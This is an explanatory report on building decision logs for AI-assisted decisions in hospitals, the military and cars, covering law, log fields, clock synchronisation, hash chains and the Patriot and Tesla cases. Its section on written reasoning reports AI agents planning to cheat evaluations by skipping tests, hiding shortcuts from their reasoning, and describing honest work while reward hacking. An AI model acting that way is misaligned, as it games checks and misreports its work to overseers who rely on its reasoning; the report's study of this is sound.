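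HIPAA does not clearly require hospitals to keep these logs for six years, though vendors and consultants often say it does. The rule's six-year period applies to written policies and procedures, and to any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires the hospital to document. It does not mention raw audit logs. The claim has some basis, because a hospital has to show that it reviewed its logs, and the record of that review arguably falls under the six years. Patients can also ask for an account of certain disclosures of their data over the previous six years, but this right excludes disclosures for treatment, which is what most entries in a hospital's log concern. Six years is still a sensible policy, and state law or a pending lawsuit may require as much or more.

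Federal certification rules for electronic health record software are more specific. Certified software must be able to record who did what to which patient's record and when, and must protect that log from alteration. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

One certification criterion, for decision support, comes close to requiring a record of overrides. The software must let users give feedback on a recommendation and must be able to export the recommendation, the action taken, the user, the date and the place. But this applies to "evidence-based" support, such as a reminder that follows a published guideline, and not to predictive models like the haemorrhage tool. The rules may therefore produce a better record of a doctor's response to a simple reminder than of a response to an AI's prediction. In December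 2025 the health department proposed removing many of its certification criteria, so a buyer should check which still apply.

### Armed forces

The AI Act does not apply to the targeting cell. *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. *Recital 24* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies the exclusion partly because public international law governs defence. That law requires feasible precautions before an attack but does not expressly require anyone to log them. The word "exclusively" leaves some doubt about whether the exclusion covers software that an army shares with the police, and Verfassungsblog points out that national security and public security are hard to separate in practice.

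American forces work mainly under internal policy. In 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems should be "traceable". Under this principle, staff should understand the technology, and its methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be open to audit. Most of that concerns how engineers built the system, so a targeting tool could meet the principle without any record of what an analyst did with a particular target nomination.

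US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires that weapons with autonomous functions allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not require a log showing how an operator exercised that judgment in a given attack. The directive covers weapon systems, so it may not apply to software that only recommends targets to analysts.

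Both are policies that the department can change on its own. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that put speed of adoption first and allowed waivers of requirements that no statute imposes. The directive remained in force after that, at least at first, since contract terms that OpenAI published a few weeks later still cited the 2023 version. But the department can abandon a log required only by its own policy more easily than one that Congress has ordered.

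Congress has so far asked mainly for reports. The defence authorisation act for 2024 requires the department to notify Congress when it changes the directive, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither provision requires a record of individual targeting decisions. Congress passes a new act every year, so the latest one is worth checking before building a military log. The Federal Records Act requires every agency, including the department, to keep adequate documentation of its decisions. But it leaves the department much discretion over what counts as adequate for a decision as small as one analyst's click.

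International commitments add little. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of states have endorsed, calls for auditable methods and documentation in much the same words as the "traceable" principle, but it is not legally binding. At the United Nations, a group of government experts had until a review conference in November 2026 to formulate elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Those elements would not be binding by themselves, and a new protocol would take effect only after twenty states had accepted it, and only for states that did. The talks have therefore not put any logging duty into force.

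| Rule | Standing in December 2026 | Records of human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 in general | Law, but not applied until December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned |
| AI Act, biometric minimum | Law, but not applied until December 2027 | Names of those who verify a match |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | Only as general system activity |
| US certification criteria | Condition for certified software | Actions on patient records; responses to guideline-based advice |
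| Federal Records Act | Binding on US agencies | Agency decisions in general |
| Authorisation acts for 2024 and 2025, provisions on autonomous weapons | Binding on the department | Not mentioned |
| "Traceable" principle and Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy | No specific duty |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | No specific duty |

### The case for stricter duties

Organisations have little reason to record their own failures voluntarily, and a vendor that logs what its displays showed may give claimants evidence that a competitor's log would not contain. A legal duty removes that disadvantage by applying to everyone. Without one, a log can have the same gap as the records from USS Vincennes, which included radar data but not the conversations on the ship's internal voice circuits.

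Cost has been the most effective objection so far. The European Parliament and Council justified the postponement partly by citing a compliance burden "heavier than expected". A log can describe a display state in a few lines, giving the score, the images open, the layout and the software version. A vendor that already controls the screen should be able to produce these lines cheaply, whereas continuous video of every screen in a hospital would be expensive to store and search. The cost rises when several suppliers' products have to exchange this information, which a small vendor may find hard to arrange without a common standard.

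Armed forces object that a targeting log would reveal intelligence sources and the limits of their systems to anyone who obtained it. This is a serious reason to restrict access to the log, but a weak reason not to keep one. Article 26 of the AI Act already treats recording and disclosure separately for police who use biometric identification on recorded footage. They must document each use in the police file and show it to the supervisory authorities on request, but they may withhold sensitive operational data. A defence ministry could likewise require a complete classified log and decide separately who may read it.

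Nobody under the time pressure that the captain of the USS Vincennes faced should have to type a justification before acting, but automatic entries take none of the operator's time. A reasonable legal minimum would therefore cover what the machine can record automatically: the output, the version, the display state, the operator's response and the time of each. The case for requiring operators to write down their reasons is weaker, because a hurried operator can comply with a stock phrase.

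## Choosing the events and fields to record

Few laws specify what a decision log should contain, so its builders must choose which events and fields to record. An event is something that happens at a particular moment and merits an entry, and a field is one item of information in that entry.

The log below is a fictional example for the missed haemorrhage. In this example, the scanner, the image archive, the AI tool, the radiologist's viewing software and the patient record system all send entries to one place. The hospital has set the tool to send an alert when the probability of a bleed is 10% or more. A CT scan consists of many images, called slices. This scanner sends a coarse set of thick slices first and a detailed set of thin slices later.

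| No. | Time | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:09:40 | Scanner | Head CT ends; 32 thick slices go to the archive, 160 thin slices wait |
| 2 | 02:12:15 | Archive | Thick slices arrive |
| 3 | 02:13:02 | AI tool | Version 3.2 starts on the thick slices; alert threshold 10%, in force since 3 March |
| 4 | 02:14:08 | AI tool | Returns a probability of 4% and highlights nothing |
| 5 | 02:14:09 | AI tool | Sends no alert, because 4% is below the threshold |
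| 6 | 02:16:04 | Viewer | Radiologist R17 opens the case, the 38th of the shift, with 22 waiting |
| 7 | 02:16:05 | Viewer | Screen has thick slices and "4%" at top right; an earlier CT from May is available |
| 8 | 02:16:40 | Archive | Thin slices arrive; the tool does not run again and the viewer displays no notice |
| 9 | 02:17:04 | Viewer | R17 signs "no haemorrhage" after displaying 29 of 32 thick slices and no other images |
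| 10 | 02:17:05 | Log software | Response to the AI: "accept (inferred)" |
| 11 | 02:58:10 | Patient record | Emergency doctor, who opened the report at 02:31, discharges the patient |
| 12 | 11:46:30 | Patient record | A second CT shows a bleed; entry linked to event 4 |

An investigator who had only the score and the signed report would probably conclude that the tool and the radiologist had both missed a visible bleed. With the full log, the investigator would also see that the thin slices arrived 24 seconds before the radiologist signed, and could consider whether the bleed was visible only on those slices. Checking this requires examining them, which nobody would have a reason to do without the archive's entries.

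### The model, its inputs and its output

The log should include the model's version because the vendor may replace the model the following week, and an investigator who ran the new version on the old scan might get a different score. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend recording a stable version for every run in *Agentic systems in computational pathology*. The threshold needs its own field because the hospital may have set it, and at a threshold of 3% the same score would have triggered an alert.

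A language model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes how a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A log that recorded only the model's version might not have shown this change. If a system keeps learning during use, like the lift in Matthias's example, the log also needs a saved copy of the system's state, because the system may behave differently a week later under the same version number.

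Each input needs an identifier, a source and two timestamps, one for when it was measured and one for when it arrived. The age of an input can matter a great deal. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes MedLog, a protocol for recording every run of a medical AI model, and its use at four sites. At one site, a hospital intensive care unit in Bern, MedLog recorded BEACON, a model that warns of failing circulation or breathing. BEACON's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the age of the patient's last laboratory measurement rose from under 2 hours to over 22, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours.

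The model partly used recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor could take a score of 0.01 as good news when it meant only that nobody had tested the patient's blood for a day. The developers had anticipated this effect, but their tests found it to be small because the tests excluded time points with missing measurements.

An input's source can matter as much as its age. The crew of the USS Vincennes linked a military identification code to the airliner, but the code may have come from another aircraft on the ground.

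The log should contain the tool's exact output, because rerunning the model after an accident may not reproduce it. At a San Diego hospital, Noori and colleagues compared repeated answers from a language model that extracted data for sepsis reports. Answers to the same question about the same patient agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% of the time when the model had to identify an infection.

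The log should record the tool's confidence both as the tool computed it and as the operator saw it. A tool may compute 0.044 but display "4%" or only "low risk", and a radiologist might react differently to each display.

### The screen and the operator

The display state has to come from the viewer, since the AI tool has no information about what else is on the screen. The entry should list the score, the open images, the layout, any warnings, and the relevant items that were available but closed, like the earlier CT in the example. Separate entries for each opening and closing show the order in which the radiologist went through the items. These entries show that the "4%" was on the screen, but they can't establish that the radiologist read it. An image might stay open for a minute because the radiologist is studying it or because they are on the phone.

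The log should record the operator's role, whether they had authority to decide alone, and a code that the hospital can match to them. Noori and colleagues note that decisions are easier to attribute to one clinician in outpatient care than in hospital teams. If three doctors share a login, the entry should mark it as shared so that nobody later blames whoever logged in first.

Workload is easy to omit because it is not part of any single decision. The viewer can automatically count the cases the radiologist has opened since the shift began and the cases still waiting. In the example, those counts are 38 and 22. They are evidence about both the hospital's staffing and whether the radiologist had a chance to look carefully.

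### The response and its reason

An operator can accept, modify, reject or ignore an AI's output. If the operator modifies it, as when a radiologist edits a draft report, the log should keep both the original and the edited version.

Logging software often infers that a person accepted a tool's output. In the example, the software recorded an acceptance because the radiologist's report matched the score, not because the radiologist clicked a button to agree. It would have made the same entry for a matching report by a radiologist who had never noticed the score. The entry at 02:17:05 is marked "inferred" so that an investigator knows this.

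The label "ignored" can be misleading. At a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, a model used signals from a wearable sensor to predict whether tetanus patients would get worse. The software recorded an alert as "handled" if a clinician interacted with it and as "ignored" otherwise. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts for the patients with the most severe disease. Noori and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been tired of alerts, unsure what they meant, or already able to see that the patient was deteriorating. The software would record an alert as "ignored" even if a nurse was treating the patient and did not touch the screen. "No response on this device" would be a more accurate label, with "dismissed" reserved for a deliberate click.

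The override reason distinguishes cases that look identical in the action field. One radiologist may reject a high score because metal in the patient's skull has distorted the image, and another because the tool has raised false alarms all week. The first problem affects one scan, but the second is a fault that someone should report to the vendor. A short menu with space for free text can capture both reasons, and operators should be able to leave it blank. The log should also record when the operator entered the reason, since a reason entered at the time of the decision is better evidence than one added after the patient came back.

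### Approvals, effects and faults

If a second person has to approve the decision, the log needs to show when approval was requested, when the approver opened the request, what the approver answered, and what information the approver had. The officer who gave the USS Vincennes permission to open fire did not know where the ship was, and an entry that read only "approved" would not have shown this.

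The log should also include escalations, in which an operator passes a case to someone more senior or more expert. Gaube and colleagues describe some arrangements in which a domain expert reviews borderline cases. The log must keep unanswered requests to distinguish a radiologist who asked for such a review at 02:16 and got no answer from one who never asked.

The effect of a decision includes the immediate action, such as a discharge or a missile launch, and the eventual outcome. The outcome may arrive months later, so the log must let people add linked entries to an old decision. "Followed by" is a safer label for these links than "caused", which may imply more than the evidence supports. In Bern, the likelihood of a further blood test within four hours was 74% after a BEACON alarm, compared with 60% at other times. Noori and colleagues point out that the alarm may have prompted some of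 these tests, or the doctors and the model may have detected the same deterioration independently.

System faults include crashes, lost connections, missing inputs and switches to a backup mode. Some are invisible to the user. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders. When the order database temporarily rejects its requests, the agent offers generic advice instead, and the customer cannot tell that anything failed. A log that records only finished answers would not show the cause. MedLog sends its first message when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes before producing an output.

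### Alerts and actions that did not happen

The most important thing to record may be that an expected event did not happen. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical accident involving an elderly woman who lives with a care robot. A neighbour finds her collapsed on the floor, and paramedics find the robot wandering about. The robot was supposed to call for help if she fell. It may have failed to detect the fall, or detected the fall but found no network connection, or placed a call that nobody answered. A log of completed actions would look the same in the first two cases, although they would need different repairs.

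If a radiologist's screen shows no alert from a detection tool, the tool may have found nothing, crashed, or never received the scan. Investigators can tell these cases apart if the log records the start and end of every run and the result of every rule that decides whether to send an alert.

Alarms that the hospital suppresses need the same treatment. In Bern, 16.5% of all BEACON alarms came in the first hour after a patient's admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. Alarms in that hour were about as frequent for patients who later deteriorated as for those who stayed stable, so the hospital reasonably stopped sending them to doctors. But suppose a patient's circulation failed 50 minutes after admission. If the log omitted suppressed alarms, an investigator might conclude that the vendor's model had failed to raise an alarm, when the hospital's rule had blocked it. The entry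 should include the alarm, the rule that stopped it and the person who approved the rule.

A hospital can list a few events it expects, each with a deadline, since nobody can log everything that fails to happen. For example, it might expect a result from the tool within five minutes of every head CT and have the log software create an entry whenever that deadline passes without one.

### Two published designs and what they omit about people

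*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder in social robots, which interact directly with people. The recorder can store sensor readings, motor positions, camera stills, sound clips, network status and the robot's decisions with their reasons. By default, it stores movements about every two seconds, camera stills about every ten, and users' commands whenever they occur. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. This works for a collision that someone notices at once, but if a missed bleed comes to light months later, its record will have been overwritten.

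Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a fault in the recorder should not affect the robot. A hospital should copy this one-way design so that a broken log never stops a radiologist from signing a report.

The draft standard makes nearly everything in the robot's operational records optional except the date, the time and a checksum for detecting errors. Even the robot's reason for a decision is optional. The draft covers people in even less detail. In its example, a user sends the robot the command "Halt" and later "Run", but there is no field for who sent the commands or what that person had seen. The operator's name is optional, and the example lists a laboratory as the operator. The draft does require contact details for the person responsible for the robot, but that person may not have been near the accident.

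The example also gives the wrong time for "Run". Its timestamp is 08:40:27, the same as for "Halt", although it sits between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. A reader can detect the error only from the record's place in the sequence, which is a good reason to number events as well as timestamp them.

Ezell and colleagues propose activity logs for AI agents, in which developers keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. These include the system prompt, the user's prompts, web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions, and records from the code that connects the model to its tools. Developers would also record details of each tool, such as its errors or, for a shopping cart, the contents before and after the agent used it. For a language model, these records explain far more than a robot's decision code could.

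The proposal adapts aviation investigators' methods for analysing human error to analyse the agent's errors. It classifies them as failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action. People appear mainly as prompts and anonymised identifiers. If an agent asks a user to approve a payment and the user clicks "yes", the log could record the click but not what the approval window displayed, how many similar requests the user had approved that hour, or whether the user had authority to spend the money.

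Both groups wanted to explain why a machine behaved as it did, so these omissions are understandable. MedLog comes closer to what a hospital needs, but it identifies the human user only where possible and has no field for the screen layout.

| Information about the person | Ethical black box | Agent activity log | MedLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Optional operator; contact for the person responsible | Anonymised identifier | Staff or patient identifier, where possible |
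| What the person saw | Robot's text replies, optional | Results that the agent returned | Outputs meant for the clinician |
| Response | Only if it is a command | Only if it is a further input | Clinical action, where available |
| Reason for the response | No field | No field | Free-text feedback |
| Workload | No field | No field | No field |

### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose the hospital also has an assistant that summarises each patient's history for the radiologist, and its reasoning includes "no blood thinners listed, so bleeding is unlikely". An investigator would want to read that because it contains an assumption to check against the patient's notes. Written reasoning can also reveal a bad plan. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning included a plan to cheat an evaluation by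 skipping the tests of its code.

But the reasoning is also text the model generates, not a record of the calculation that led to the answer, and it can leave out factors that affected the answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements of this, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). They come from a small training run, not part of any production model, that Google analysed to estimate how training affects a model's written reasoning. The measurements concern shortcuts, solutions that earn a high score without properly doing the task.

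During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions stayed roughly constant, so direct training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

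The percentages apply to that one run and do not predict how often a hospital's assistant would leave something out. They do suggest that a shortcut mentioned in the logged reasoning gives an investigator a strong lead, while reasoning that mentions no shortcut is only weak evidence that the model did the task properly.

A model's written reasoning can also be false. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with openly available models. In some experiments, training included a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described actually solving the problem.

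Investigators should therefore check written reasoning against other entries, as they would check a witness's account. If the assistant wrote that it had compared the new scan with the one from May, the archive should have an entry for its request to open the May scan. Lu and colleagues list reports of tests that nobody performed among the risks of AI agents in pathology. Investigators should also check a radiologist's reason for an override, since people too may leave out or misremember what influenced them.

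The log should keep the model's reasoning separate from any explanation shown to the operator, as MedLog does, because only the explanation could have influenced the operator. A hospital should also ask whether the vendor penalised the contents of the reasoning during training. Ezell and colleagues note that such penalties can lead models to hide undesirable behaviour.

### How much to record

Storage is rarely a good reason to leave out the fields above. A department that makes 400 decisions a day, with 12 events per decision and 2 KB per event, produces about 10 MB of logs a day, or 3.5 GB a year. Continuous video of a single screen at 1 Mbit/s takes about 11 GB a day, more than a thousand times the daily volume of the logs.

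Copying the scans into the log would take even more space. A slice of 512 by 512 pixels at two bytes per pixel takes about half a megabyte, so a scan of 160 thin slices takes about 84 MB, and 400 such scans take about 34 GB. The log should therefore hold an identifier for each scan, and the archive should keep the scan for as long as the log is kept.

A monitoring tool that runs continuously creates more log entries than there are decisions. The Bern unit collected 223,840 MedLog records from 212 patients in 114 days, more than a thousand per patient. At 2 KB each, these records would need only about 4 MB of storage a day.

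| Part of the record | Minimum | Fuller | Excessive for most purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Version and threshold | All settings, system prompt, saved state if it keeps learning | A new copy of the model for every decision |
| Inputs | Identifier, source and age | Missing and late items | A second copy of every image |
| Output | Exact output and stated confidence | Written reasoning | Every internal value in the network |
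| Display | Items open and available at the decision | Each opening and closing, one still image at signing | Continuous video, eye tracking |
| Operator | Identity code, role, time spent on the case | Workload, judgement before seeing the AI's output | Every keystroke, heart rate |
| Response | Accept, modify, reject or no response; any required approval | Optional override reason, escalations | A compulsory essay for every case |
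| Effect and faults | Immediate action, failures, suppressed alerts | Later outcome, missed deadlines | Every routine message from every device |

The minimum goes a little beyond what the law could reasonably require, mainly by adding the operator, the inputs and the suppressed alerts. The software can collect almost all of it without anyone typing it in. The fuller version is also feasible, since one 300 KB still image for each of 400 decisions would add only 120 MB a day. Its main drawbacks are the work of connecting several suppliers' products and the amount of information it collects about staff.

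A hospital could keep the minimum record for every decision and a detailed record for some. Noori and colleagues suggest detailed records during pilot studies, after major updates, for random samples and when a case meets a risk criterion. A risk criterion is a poor choice on its own if it relies on the AI's score. The missed haemorrhage scored 4%, so a hospital that kept detailed records only for high scores would have had just the minimum record for the case it most needed to investigate. Random samples should therefore include low scores, and the hospital should keep detailed records of every case for some weeks after an update.

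The excessive version collects far more about patients and staff than most inquiries could use, and somebody has to protect and search it all. How much is excessive depends on how information reaches the decision-maker. A radiologist gets most of it from a screen, so a microphone in the reading room would add little. The captain of the Vincennes got the airliner's altitude from people speaking on an internal circuit that nobody recorded. A recording of that circuit belongs in the minimum for a ship's combat centre, and would take about 700 MB a day at telephone quality (64 kbit/s).

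## Keeping the record accurate, unaltered and available

A log with all the right fields can still be inadequate for an inquiry if the recorder was off at the time, the computers' clocks showed different times, someone altered an entry afterwards, or the organisation that holds the log cannot or will not produce it. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

### The recorders left off in 1991

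On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, which tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires at them, was protecting the air base there but did not fire at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (GAO, 1992), a report by Congress's audit office, traced the failure to how the Patriot's computer calculated time.

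The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment it started. A tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer rounded it to 24 bits, so the calculated time fell further behind every hour. After 8 hours, the error shifted the radar's search area for a missile by about 55 metres. The Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours, so its error had grown to about a third of a second and the search area was off by 687 metres.

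The Patriot had no built-in recorder. Portable recorders were available, but US commanders decided not to use them because they believed a recorder could make the system shut down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and on 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after 8 hours. The error grows steadily, so the shift would reach 50% after about 20 hours, at which point the Patriot can no longer track its target.

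Army officials did not make that calculation because they assumed other users were not running their systems for 8 hours or more. They corrected the software by 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how many hours that meant. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds.

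The Israeli recordings exposed the fault two weeks before the deaths, but the Army failed to turn them into a usable instruction in time. Recordings from American batteries might have corrected the officials' assumption, since they would have included how long each battery had been running. The missing data also left the Patriot's wartime performance uncertain. More than a year after the war, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) reported that no data existed to judge it conclusively.

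The commanders had a sensible reason to leave the recorders off, whether or not their fear was justified, because a battery that shuts down during an attack is worse than an unrecorded one. A recorder must therefore be unable to stop the system it records, and the people who depend on the system must have good reason to believe this. The one-way link in Winfield and colleagues' ethical black box meets the first condition if the recorder has its own power and storage and the system never waits for a reply from it. If the recorder falls behind, it drops events and records how many.

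To meet the second condition, engineers can unplug the recorder, fill its disk and send it corrupted data while the system runs at full load and the operators watch.

A system that doesn't wait for confirmation that each log entry has been stored can lose the last few events before a power cut, and those may be the most important ones. For a decision that can wait, such as a bank loan, it is reasonable for the software to refuse to proceed until the log has stored the entry.

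A recorder can also fail without anyone noticing, so it should write a "still running" entry every minute, and a separate computer should alert a named person when those entries stop. If someone switches the recorder off on purpose, the log should record who did it and why.

### Clocks that disagree

The entries in a decision log come from several computers, whose clocks may disagree. Suppose a doctor signs an order for a blood thinner at about the moment an AI tool warns that the patient may be bleeding. The viewer that displays the alert logs "alert shown" at 02:41:07.3, and the prescribing system, which has its own clock, logs "order signed" at 02:41:09.1. The doctor appears to have seen the alert and signed 1.8 seconds later, but whether that happened depends on the offset, which is how far one clock is ahead of the other.

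| Offset of the prescribing system's clock | Time of signing on the viewer's clock | Order of events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 02:41:09.1 | Alert first, by 1.8 seconds |
| Exactly 3 seconds fast | 02:41:06.1 | Signature first, by 1.2 seconds |
| Unknown, but within 3 seconds either way | Between 02:41:06.1 and 02:41:12.1 | Cannot be established |

If the clock was 3 seconds fast, someone reading the uncorrected log would wrongly conclude that the doctor ignored a warning. If nobody knows the offset, the log can't establish whether the warning appeared before the doctor signed. Timestamps from two different clocks establish the order of events only when the gap between them is larger than the possible error in the offset. Even when the order is clear, a doctor who signed 1.8 seconds after an alert appeared may not have had time to read it.

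Offsets of a few seconds are easy to acquire. An ordinary quartz clock might gain or lose 20 parts in a million, which is 1.7 seconds a day, or 24 seconds in two weeks. The usual remedy is for every computer to compare its clock regularly with the same time server, using the Network Time Protocol. The computer notes the time t1 when it sends a request. The server notes t2 when the request arrives and t3 when it replies, and the computer notes t4 when the reply arrives. The offset is then:

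offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

Suppose the four times, in seconds, are 10.000, 11.530, 11.531 and 10.061. The offset is (1.530 + 1.470) / 2 = 1.500, so the computer is 1.5 seconds slow. The formula assumes that both messages took equally long to travel. Together they took 0.060 seconds, so the result could be wrong by up to 0.030 seconds if one message took almost all of that time. That is accurate enough for timing human actions such as reading and signing.

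Clock synchronisation can fail, so each computer should also log the result of every clock check, including the offset, the possible error and the server it used. An investigator can then correct the times, and someone else can verify the corrections. Nobody should overwrite the original timestamps.

Logs should also use Coordinated Universal Time, since in Berlin 02:14 happens twice on the night the clocks go back. Military units often take their time from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam. When that happens, the log should record when the signal was lost and how far the clock may have drifted since.

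Investigators can sometimes tell which of two events came first without relying on clocks. If the viewer sends the number of each displayed alert to the prescribing system, and the prescribing system stores the latest number with each signed order, an order that carries an alert's number must have been signed after that alert was displayed. An order without the number wasn't necessarily signed before the alert, because the message may have arrived late.

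### Altered entries and hash chains

Anyone who can write to a log can usually also rewrite it. A hash chain makes later changes detectable but does not prevent them.

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, often called a fingerprint. The same text always has the same fingerprint, a change of one character produces a completely different one, and with a good function it is impractical to find a second text that has the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, the fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry before it:

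h_i = H(h_(i−1) || r_i)

Here r_i is the text of entry i, h_i is its fingerprint, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0.

The table below applies this to three entries from the missed haemorrhage. Suppose somebody at the vendor later changes the score in the first entry from 4% to 14%. The hospital's alert threshold was 10%, so the change would make it look as if the tool had found the bleed and the radiologist had ignored it. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas those from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64.

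| Entry | Text | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14:08, tool returns 4% | 7c1e | b902 |
| 2 | 02:16:05, screen displays "4%" | 3fa8 | d417 |
| 3 | 02:17:04, radiologist signs "no haemorrhage" | e05b | 61cc |

If the forger changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the first fingerprint will get b902 instead of the stored 7c1e. A more careful forger would recalculate all three fingerprints, and the chain would then be consistent again. (The forger would also have to change the "4%" in the second entry, which is a good reason to log the display separately.)

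Anchoring the chain protects against recalculation by giving the latest fingerprint to someone outside the forger's control. If the log software had sent e05b to an outside timestamping service at 02:20, the forged chain's last fingerprint, 61cc, would not match it. The forger cannot construct a false history that ends in e05b.

Anchoring protects only the entries made before the anchor. Anchoring a log every ten minutes instead of once a day cuts the time in which someone could rewrite a new entry undetected from up to a day to at most ten minutes. The anchor should include the number of entries, because otherwise someone could delete the last few and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The service receives only the fingerprint and the count, which reveal nothing about the patient.

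If data-protection law requires the hospital to erase an entry, nobody can recalculate that entry's link in the chain. Designers can avoid this by chaining a fingerprint of each entry instead of its text, so that the hospital can erase the text and keep the fingerprint. Each entry should include some random characters, because an outsider could otherwise guess a short entry such as "4%" and test the guess against the fingerprint.

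An intact, anchored chain proves that the entries have not changed since the software anchored them, but not that they were true. If the logging software wrote "accepted" for a radiologist who never noticed the score, the chain preserves that error. It also cannot reveal that an entry was never made. The USS Vincennes did not record its internal voice circuits, and a hash chain on its data tapes would not have supplied the missing recordings. Finding false or missing entries requires comparing the log with an independent source, such as the image archive's list of the scans it sent.

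### Benavides v. Tesla

A custodian with a stake in the outcome can defeat an inquiry without altering the log, by failing to find it. A Florida court faced this problem after a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. According to Insurance Journal (2026), his Model S went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing next to it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

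The car's computer had packed its camera and sensor data into a file that Tesla calls a snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that the car uploaded the snapshot right after the crash and Tesla's servers confirmed that it had arrived. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as is standard for Teslas.

Benavides's family and Angulo sued, and from May 2023 their lawyers asked Tesla for the data. Judge Beth Bloom described what followed in *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Tesla looked for the snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts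 recovered the whole snapshot and evidence that Tesla had received it.

Bloom found that the data had been on Tesla's servers all along. She called Tesla's failure to find it negligent, but did not find enough evidence that the company had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related costs and fees but refused to penalise it by deciding the case in their favour, partly because they had the data three months before the trial.

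Whether the central copy was deleted is still disputed. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted it. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that the relevant data was never deleted or corrupted.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% at fault and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Both sides had relied on the snapshot, which showed that the car detected a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, or 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact at 62 mph. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn the driver, while Tesla's lawyer argued that a driver who was watching the road would have had time to react.

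In its motion, Tesla attributes the detection to a "shadow mode", which collected data for developing future features and could neither brake nor steer. If so, an entry such as "pedestrian detected" could mislead readers into thinking the car could act on it. The log should record which component made a detection and whether its output could reach the brakes or the driver's screen.

Tesla also argued that the dispute over the data had unfairly influenced the jury. It said Judge Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue that it proved "consciousness of guilt" on liability. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal.

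Tesla appealed. *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), a page that tracks the case, still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which the business lobby filed in support of Tesla, contests the liability verdict and the size of the punitive award but does not list the handling of the data among its issues.

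A state judge was harsher on Tesla in a different Florida case, which concerned test records, not crash data. CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the judge's finding that Tesla had acted wilfully or with "deliberate disregard" of two orders from 2023. Tesla produced 123,000 pages of the records and related documents in July 2025. The judge in Benavides did not find enough evidence of wilful conduct.

The plaintiffs in Benavides needed to know that the file existed and where it was, which a receipt would have told them but a hash chain would not. Whenever a vendor's server accepts a file, it could return a receipt with the file's fingerprint, the time and the index number under which it is stored, and send a copy to someone outside the company. Anyone could then check a claim that the file never arrived. In Benavides, the only known confirmation outside Tesla was in the wrecked car's memory.

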